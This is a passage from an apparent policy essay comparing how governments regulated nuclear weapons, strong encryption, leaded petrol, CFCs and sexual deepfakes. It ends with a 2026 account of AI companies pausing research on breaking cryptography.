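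Security promises can also lose their value. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine assurances about its borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Other governments may now be less willing to give up weapons for similar assurances.

### What the restrictions have cost

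The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. India has long called this discriminatory. The five promised to work towards disarmament, but they still have their weapons and are modernising them. A rule made before the first bomb could have applied equally to everyone. By 1968 the countries that had the bomb were unwilling to disarm, so the negotiators accepted unequal rights.

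Secrecy had drawbacks too. A 1946 American law automatically classified whole categories of nuclear information and kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress changed it in 1954. Issues in Science and Technology argues that the rules also blocked legitimate research and helped officials silence critics. Sharing technology was also risky. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace, an American programme launched in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it also helped create the inspection system.

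Enforcement can hurt people who had no part in a weapons programme. UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s contributed to severe civilian hardship. Military strikes can also backfire. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack led Iraq to begin a more determined, secret weapons programme.

### The strikes on Iran

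In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the limits, enriching some uranium to 60 per cent. Uranium at that level needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate of this stockpile on 13 June 2025 as 440.9 kilograms. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

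On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

Iran then passed a law restricting its cooperation with inspectors. By November 2025, according to the IAEA's director general, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but they still had no access to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes on nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station.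 The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV.

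The strikes damaged the plants that Iran would find hardest to replace, so they probably delayed any attempt to make more highly enriched uranium. But they also ended monitoring of the uranium Iran already had, which is much easier to move and hide than an enrichment plant. The IAEA aims to detect within a month if enough of this material for a bomb goes missing. By November 2026, it had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

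## Strong encryption, where export controls failed

From the 1970s until 2000, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad by requiring export licences, even though anyone could copy the software onto a floppy disk. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because enrichment plants are large, specialised and hard to hide, but encryption software has no comparable chokepoint.

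### What strong encryption does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It is strong if nobody knows a practical way to read the message without the key, even with very powerful computers. Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the small padlock in a web browser shows that encryption is protecting the connection. Anyone who intercepts a customer's bank details sees only gibberish.

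Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption, and the sender and receiver needed copies of the same key. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a system in which people publish one key for scrambling messages to them and keep another private for reading those messages.

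The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would stop it from reading them. Police had similar fears about wiretaps. Encryption is dual-use, because the same program can protect a bank transfer or a drug dealer's orders.

The NSA first tried to stop research on cryptography, the science of codes. According to Vermeer, it failed to persuade the US National Science Foundation to stop funding the work. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that holding a symposium on the subject could break arms-export law. The press accused the agency of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began talking to universities instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research. Vermeer attributes the government's early success to this consensus, which broke down as businesses came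 to need encryption.

### The 40-bit limit

American law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them. In 1992 the software industry and the NSA agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad.

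Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion, which is a small number for computers. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and two larger machines to find the key to a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, won a public challenge by breaking a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. He used about 250 idle computers, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed, trying every key would take:

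| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 82 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 4 × 10²³ years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possibilities. Even 56 bits, the key length in the US government's civilian standard, soon proved too short. In 1997 thousands of volunteers found a 56-bit key in about three months by sharing the work over the internet. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

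The US government wanted exported encryption to be weak enough for the NSA to break. The limit made some sense while only a rich state could break such encryption. Once a student could do it in an afternoon, weak encryption exposed foreign customers to criminals as well as to the NSA.

### Phil Zimmermann and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He did so partly because of a Senate bill that called on communications companies to give the government readable copies of messages when the law allowed. Somebody posted PGP on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad.

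In 1993 US Customs began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, and volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version of PGP by scanning its printed code.

In 1993, the Clinton administration tried a compromise called the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, but two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key to every chip. Police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves. Supporters thought this arrangement, known as key escrow, would give businesses strong protection without ending lawful wiretaps.

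Critics objected that users would have to trust a secret cipher and the agencies holding the keys. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American officials could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to evade the police access. The chip sent the information that police needed along with each call, but checked it with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. By trying one forgery after another, a user could find one that the chip accepted, which took about 40 minutes on average, and then make calls that the spare key could not unlock. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and by 1996 the project had effectively ended.

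### Bernstein and Junger in court

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials told him he needed a licence to publish the code abroad, and in 1995 he sued.

While the case was under way, the administration moved commercial encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. RCFP's *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reports that in 1997 a district court rejected the new rules too, as an unlawful restraint on speech before publication. The government appealed, but in May 1999 the appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein, and the majority described the rules as a licensing scheme for publication. Global Freedom of Expression's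 *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes that the court treated programming language as speech but stressed that not all software is expression.

This ruling never became a binding precedent, although campaigners often cite it as the decision that ended the controls. In September 1999 the appeal court's chief judge withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government had announced two weeks earlier that it would relax the rules, and the larger panel never issued a decision.

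Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but would need a licence to export it electronically. In April 2000 another appeal court ruled that the US Constitution protects source code as speech, an argument that could also limit licensing requirements for publishing AI model weights. The court said national security could still justify restrictions, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the government's new rules.

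### Why the government relaxed the rules

From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop systems with spare keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified officials. Some reviews and embargoes remained.

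The controls could do little to stop determined users from getting strong encryption. Anyone with PGP could copy it for free, and a programmer who could not get a copy could write a similar program from the published mathematics. Foreign companies also sold encryption. In 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

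Online shops, banks and hospitals also needed encryption to send private information safely over the internet. In 1996 a report by the US National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Vermeer calls this the beginning of the end for the controls, and cites evidence that American software companies had lost sales to foreign competitors.

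The court cases added pressure, but commerce and foreign competition probably mattered more. Even if the government had won in court, foreign companies would still have sold strong encryption and American companies would still have lost customers.

Vermeer thinks the export controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. Many people used whatever encryption came with their software, so a weak default left them with weak protection. But motivated users, who probably worried the security agencies most, could still get strong encryption.

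### Weak ciphers that outlasted the controls

Programmers had built weak "export-grade" options into internet software so that American products could communicate with their foreign versions. Many left these options in place after 2000, often to avoid cutting off old equipment.

In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a method of encryption. An attacker who controlled part of the connection could change the browser's request so that the website offered a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit for RSA. RSA keys are longer than the keys in the table because an attacker can break one by finding the two prime numbers behind it, without trying every key. Finding them for a 512-bit key took about half a day and $100 of rented computing power. Several popular browsers accepted the weak key because of a bug, and roughly a third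 of encrypted websites would supply one. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website.

Researchers announced a related flaw, Logjam, two months later. It affected connections that used Diffie and Hellman's method, including those to about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Many sites shared the same 512-bit number in their calculations, so an attacker could spend about a week preparing for that number and then break each connection in about a minute.

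There is little public evidence that criminals used either flaw, so the known damage is mainly years of exposure and the cost of repairs. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to weaknesses that researchers revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries. One of its ciphers reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a laptop could search in about a minute. The US government repealed its export rules in 2000 but could not remove the weak options from software and equipment already in use.

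### Did the feared harm come?

In 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress that widespread encryption without spare keys would "devastate" the ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism. For years, official figures gave little support to this warning. In 2012 American courts reported four cases in which encryption had defeated police wiretaps, the first since they began counting.

The problem then grew as Apple, WhatsApp and other companies began encrypting phones and messages by default. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver have the keys, so the company cannot hand over readable messages even if a judge orders it to. In 2019 American police encountered encryption in more than 450 wiretaps and could not read the messages in most of them. These figures exclude investigations in which police never applied for a wiretap because they expected it to fail. Child-protection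 groups also warn that companies cannot find and report images of abuse in messages they cannot read.

But the police have sometimes exaggerated the problem. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, and later admitted it had counted many more than once. Investigators also have evidence they lacked in the 1990s, such as location records and online backups. In 2020 European police announced they had broken into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and the operation led to more than 6,500 arrests over the next three years.

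The NSA also found other ways to collect intelligence. Documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme to weaken commercial encryption and get around it, partly by influencing technical standards. Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the agency lost to encryption, because its successes and failures are secret.

Some of the harm officials feared did occur, but later and on a smaller scale than they expected. The figures also leave out the fraud, theft and spying that encryption has prevented, which nobody can count.

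### The continuing dispute over lawful access

Police in many countries still want companies to be able to unlock messages when a judge approves. They argue that courts have long been able to authorise home searches and phone taps, and that a company should not be able to make evidence inaccessible even with a court order.

Most cryptographers reply that a way in for the police is also a way in for anyone who steals or misuses it. In 2024 American officials revealed that Chinese hackers, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

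Britain has pressed companies hardest. In early 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British users. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but the press reported in October that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users. In November 2025 European Union governments settled their position on child-abuse material, leaving out an earlier proposal to force companies to scan private messages.

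### The NSA's request to AI companies in 2026

The NSA, which tried to limit who could have strong encryption in the 1990s, was worried in 2026 about AI that could find new ways to break it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work.

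*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that all three companies paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. On 8 December the agency denied that it wanted to slow technological progress. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

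In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

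Neither the government nor the companies named the affected ciphers. Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the lack of information is causing panic, which could lead organisations to rush the change and disrupt important systems.

There is a reasonable case for a pause. Someone who learned to break a common cipher could read messages recorded years earlier, and fixing the cipher later would not make those messages secret again. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the research. Few laboratories can do this work, so the government has a chokepoint it lacked in the 1990s. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies handle the research.

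However, the chokepoint may not last long. Geo News cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, foreign researchers could find the same weaknesses before even Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing their own encryption.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that Anthropic has banned customers from using its Claude models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic expects this to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model, but acknowledges that its safeguards may block legitimate work, including the design of new ciphers. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, argues that engineers need these tools to understand the weaknesses and build replacements. Few users are cryptographers, so the ban could affect a small share of sessions and still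 block much of this work.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants to restrict disclosure without slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer cooperation with security agencies and giving defenders time before discoveries become public. But she argues that people come to trust ciphers that survive attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

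The history of export controls supports much of Goldwasser's position. The controls failed partly because the mathematics was already public. Only a few people know the details of the new findings, so keeping them secret for a few months is more realistic than the old controls were. A long halt to American research would be harder to justify, because foreign laboratories could continue while American defenders learned less about which ciphers to replace.

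## Leaded petrol and CFCs, regulated after worldwide use

The United States tried to restrict strong encryption before it spread, but governments put no lasting national limits on leaded petrol or chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used to cool refrigerators and propel hairspray, until people around the world were using them. The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop both. Leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world for 98 years. Governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after the first scientific warning, early enough to prevent most of the damage that scientists now think CFCs would have done.

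### The deaths of 1924 and the Surgeon General's study

In early car engines, fuel often ignited at the wrong moment, a fault called knocking that wasted power and damaged the engine. In 1921 Midgley, who worked for General Motors, found that a tiny amount of tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. Alcohol worked too, but drivers would have needed far more of it and General Motors could not patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey then set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive.

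In October 1924 tetraethyl lead poisoned workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80 per cent of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Workers had also died at other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales while the US Surgeon General, the head of the federal health service, investigated the danger.

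The deaths showed that the concentrated additive could kill the people who made it. Nobody knew whether the much smaller amounts of lead in car exhaust would harm everyone else. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought they would. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. At the Surgeon General's hearing in May, an Ethyl executive called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the industry should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

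The Surgeon General gave a committee of experts about seven months to study leaded petrol. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who used the fuel, others who did not, and factory workers with known exposure to lead. It found no definite case of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if companies followed safety rules, and Ethyl returned it to sale that year. The committee also warned that widespread use might create hazards it had not seen, and asked the government to continue the research. For the next four decades the government left most of that research to the industry.

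### Why the study missed the harm

Lead builds up in the body over years, mostly in the bones, but Ohio's drivers had been using leaded petrol for less than three years. Few cars ran on it, so the air contained far less lead than it would later. The committee looked for obvious illness in working men and tested no children, whose developing brains are the most vulnerable to lead.

Even a study of children would have needed to be large. At the levels that car exhaust produced, lead took a few IQ points from very many children without making most of them visibly ill. IQ scores vary widely anyway, with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average loss of 3 points, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would have to test

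2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² ≈ 390

children in each of two groups, one exposed to lead and one not. As leaded petrol spread, researchers could no longer find an unexposed group.

Widespread lead contamination misled scientists for decades about how much lead in the body was natural. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, found lead in people who had little contact with petrol and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. If Patterson was right, the people Kehoe had used as a baseline were also contaminated.

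### The long phase-out

In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting lead in petrol to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that few published studies supported the proposal and that the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would back it publicly. The agency argued that the law let it take prudent measures without irrefutable proof, and in 1976 it defeated Ethyl's lawsuit against the rule. Car design also helped. From the mid-1970s most new American cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust.

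The evidence improved as the use of lead in petrol declined. Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37 per cent, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. The EPA then tightened its limits with much more confidence.

Other countries took longer to phase out leaded petrol, and the industry continued to resist. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how Octel, which made the additive, placed newspaper advertisements in New Zealand under the heading "Unleaded petrol and cancer". The advertisements were about benzene, a carcinogen in the exhaust of high-octane unleaded petrol, and did not mention that leaded petrol also contained likely carcinogens. New Zealand's energy minister began to waver over the phase-out in late 1994, but the country completed it in 1996. In 2002, when a United Nations partnership began helping poorer countries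 to switch, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. Algeria, the last of them, used up its supply in July 2021, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* ranks leaded petrol as by far the most profound episode of lead exposure in history, ahead of those in the Roman Empire and early modern Europe. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points each. UN officials said that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That figure is rough because lead contributes to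 common illnesses such as heart disease, and doctors can rarely tell whom it killed.

The phase-out protected later generations, but it could not restore the abilities that people had lost from breathing lead as children. Lead from exhaust also remains in the soil beside busy roads.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

From about 1930, manufacturers used CFCs to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs are not flammable, have low toxicity and hardly react with anything near the ground. Companies later used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics.

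Because CFCs are so stable, they last long enough for air currents to carry them to the stratosphere. The ozone layer there, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Ultraviolet radiation breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule (O₃). The second releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The loss is fastest over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air there that is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert the chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns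 in spring.

### From the 1974 warning to the ozone hole

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the first warning that CFCs could destroy ozone in June 1974. They based it on laboratory chemistry and the amount of CFCs that industry was releasing, and had not measured any loss of ozone.

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because pumps and other gases could replace them. Many American shoppers stopped buying spray cans before any law restricted CFCs in them. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. Sweden, Norway and Canada also restricted them. World CFC production fell for a few years, then rose again as companies sold more for cooling, foam and cleaning.

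In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent, so a government that had waited for better evidence would have had good reason to wait longer.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Forecasters had left out the ozone-destroying reactions that take place on icy clouds. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes the threat as far worse than scientists had forecast.

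### The Montreal Protocol and its tightening

On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They did this before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole. Strong evidence came within weeks, when measurements from aircraft flown into the hole showed high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) where ozone was low.

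Halving CFC use would not have been enough, because the gases would have kept accumulating. But the Montreal Protocol made later changes fairly easy. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts to a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds all of them without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify.

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
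| 1987 | Richer countries agree to halve their use of the main CFCs; developing countries get ten extra years |
| 1990 | Members agree to end CFC use by 2000 in richer countries and by 2010 in developing ones, and create a fund to help developing countries |
| 1992 | Members bring forward the richer countries' deadline to 1996 and start limiting HCFCs, a milder replacement for CFCs |
| 1997 | Members agree to license imports and exports, partly to catch smugglers |
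| 2016 | The Kigali Amendment adds HFCs, replacements that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate |

Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026).

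### A slow recovery

In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the treaty, assuming that CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The EPA has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

The ozone layer will take decades to recover. The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their current policies. The UN weather agency's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole. The full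 version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The wait is long because CFCs break down slowly. CFC-11, the gas foam makers used most, lasts an average of about 52 years in the atmosphere, and CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about 102 years. If all emissions had stopped in 2000, about 38 per cent of the CFC-11 and 61 per cent of the CFC-12 then in the air would still be there in 2050. Old refrigerators and foam also continue to leak CFCs.

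Weather can hide this trend from one year to the next. WMO (2026) describes the 2025 ozone hole as one of the smallest in recent decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and said it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

Gaps in the treaty may cause further delay. The treaty still allows companies to make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this production would escape and that production would decline. But Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical loss at 3.6 per cent, and feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and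 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann and colleagues estimate that feedstock emissions could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. The treaty also leaves out dichloromethane, an industrial chemical that breaks down faster than CFCs. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* found that Chinese emissions nearly tripled between 2011 and 2019. If world emissions stayed at the 2019 level, they could delay Antarctic recovery by around five years.

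### How scientists traced illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 became a test of whether anyone would notice violations of the ban. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so the concentration of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen steadily. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012.

Scientists can estimate emissions of a gas like CFC-11 by comparing how much sunlight destroys with how much the amount in the air changes. Suppose, in round figures, that sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes a year but the amount in the air falls by only 30,000 tonnes. The other 70,000 tonnes must have been replaced by new emissions. Using this method, Montzka's group found that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. They concluded that leaks from old equipment were unlikely to explain the rise and that somebody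 was probably making CFC-11 again.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind records, and traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

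China inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some of the people responsible. World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase.

The treaty had no inspectors who could enter the factories, so enforcement depended on instruments that happened to be downwind and on China's willingness to act. Scientists could not locate the rest of the increase because much of the world has no suitable monitoring stations nearby. In November 2026, treaty members discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements. The existing network is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

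### Why late action on CFCs worked

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control production without regulating everyone who owned a refrigerator. The big producers were also well placed to sell the replacements. Once American companies expected restrictions at home, they preferred a treaty that bound their foreign competitors too.

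Few good substitutes for CFCs in cooling and foam were ready in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when further restrictions looked unlikely and nobody would have paid more for a substitute. The Montreal Protocol helped to create substitutes by guaranteeing a market for them. Electronics companies found that they could clean many circuit boards with water-based products instead of CFCs, or skip the cleaning.

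Trade penalties gave other countries a reason to join the treaty. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside it and later restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, which threatened exporters of refrigerators and cars. China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs through a fund. In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029.

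Leaded petrol shared some of these advantages. A handful of companies made the additive, and refiners had other ways to prevent engine knock. But its makers had less to gain from a switch, no treaty penalised countries that kept using it, and for decades the main expert on its safety worked for the industry. Poorer countries received little organised help until 2002, and the last 117 countries using leaded petrol then stopped by 2021.

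### Does the Montreal Protocol show that regulators can wait?

Supporters of regulating technologies after they spread can reasonably cite the Montreal Protocol. CFCs were in homes and factories worldwide, and industry said it could not easily replace them, but governments phased them out under it. This is strong evidence against the claim that a widely used technology is always beyond control.

Governments restricted CFCs after the chemicals had spread worldwide, but before most of the expected harm had occurred. Most of the forecast skin cancers were still decades away, and governments agreed to the first cuts before they had proof. If regulators had waited for the harm to become plain, they would have repeated the course of leaded petrol. American officials had a warning about that fuel in 1925 but let sales resume because a short study had found no victims among drivers.

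CFCs also cannot copy themselves. Once factories stop making them, the amount in the air slowly falls, so later action could undo much of the damage (the quantity r in the earlier inequality). If someone released a mirror bacterium that could survive in the wild, closing the laboratory would not stop it from multiplying.

The same approach has had less success with carbon dioxide, although governments began negotiating a climate treaty only a few years after the Montreal Protocol. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, and replacing those fuels means rebuilding power stations, vehicles and heating systems, whereas CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products that used them.

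Luck also limited the damage from CFCs. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, noted that bromine is far more destructive to ozone than chlorine, atom for atom. He said that if manufacturers had chosen bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole could have covered the world year-round in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

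## Sexual deepfakes, an AI use regulated after release

Unlike the CFC treaty, most laws against sexual deepfakes came after the harm was clear. Sexual deepfakes are realistic AI-made images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual acts without their consent. People began making them in 2017, but the United States made publishing them a federal crime only in 2025, and the European Union did not ban the tools for making them until December 2026. The technology first became famous for sexual images of real women, so poor forecasting, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma, does not explain the delay.

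### From a web forum to app stores

In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" used AI to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum for these videos in February 2018, but other people already had the software. Making a convincing video still took time and some skill, and most victims were famous. In 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company, found 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as in December 2018. It classed 96 per cent of them as pornographic.

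Later tools required no skill, and people used them on classmates, colleagues and former partners. DeepNude, an app that produced fake nudes from ordinary photographs of women, appeared in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but copies kept circulating. Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) reported that by July 2020, users of a similar tool on the messaging service Telegram had shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

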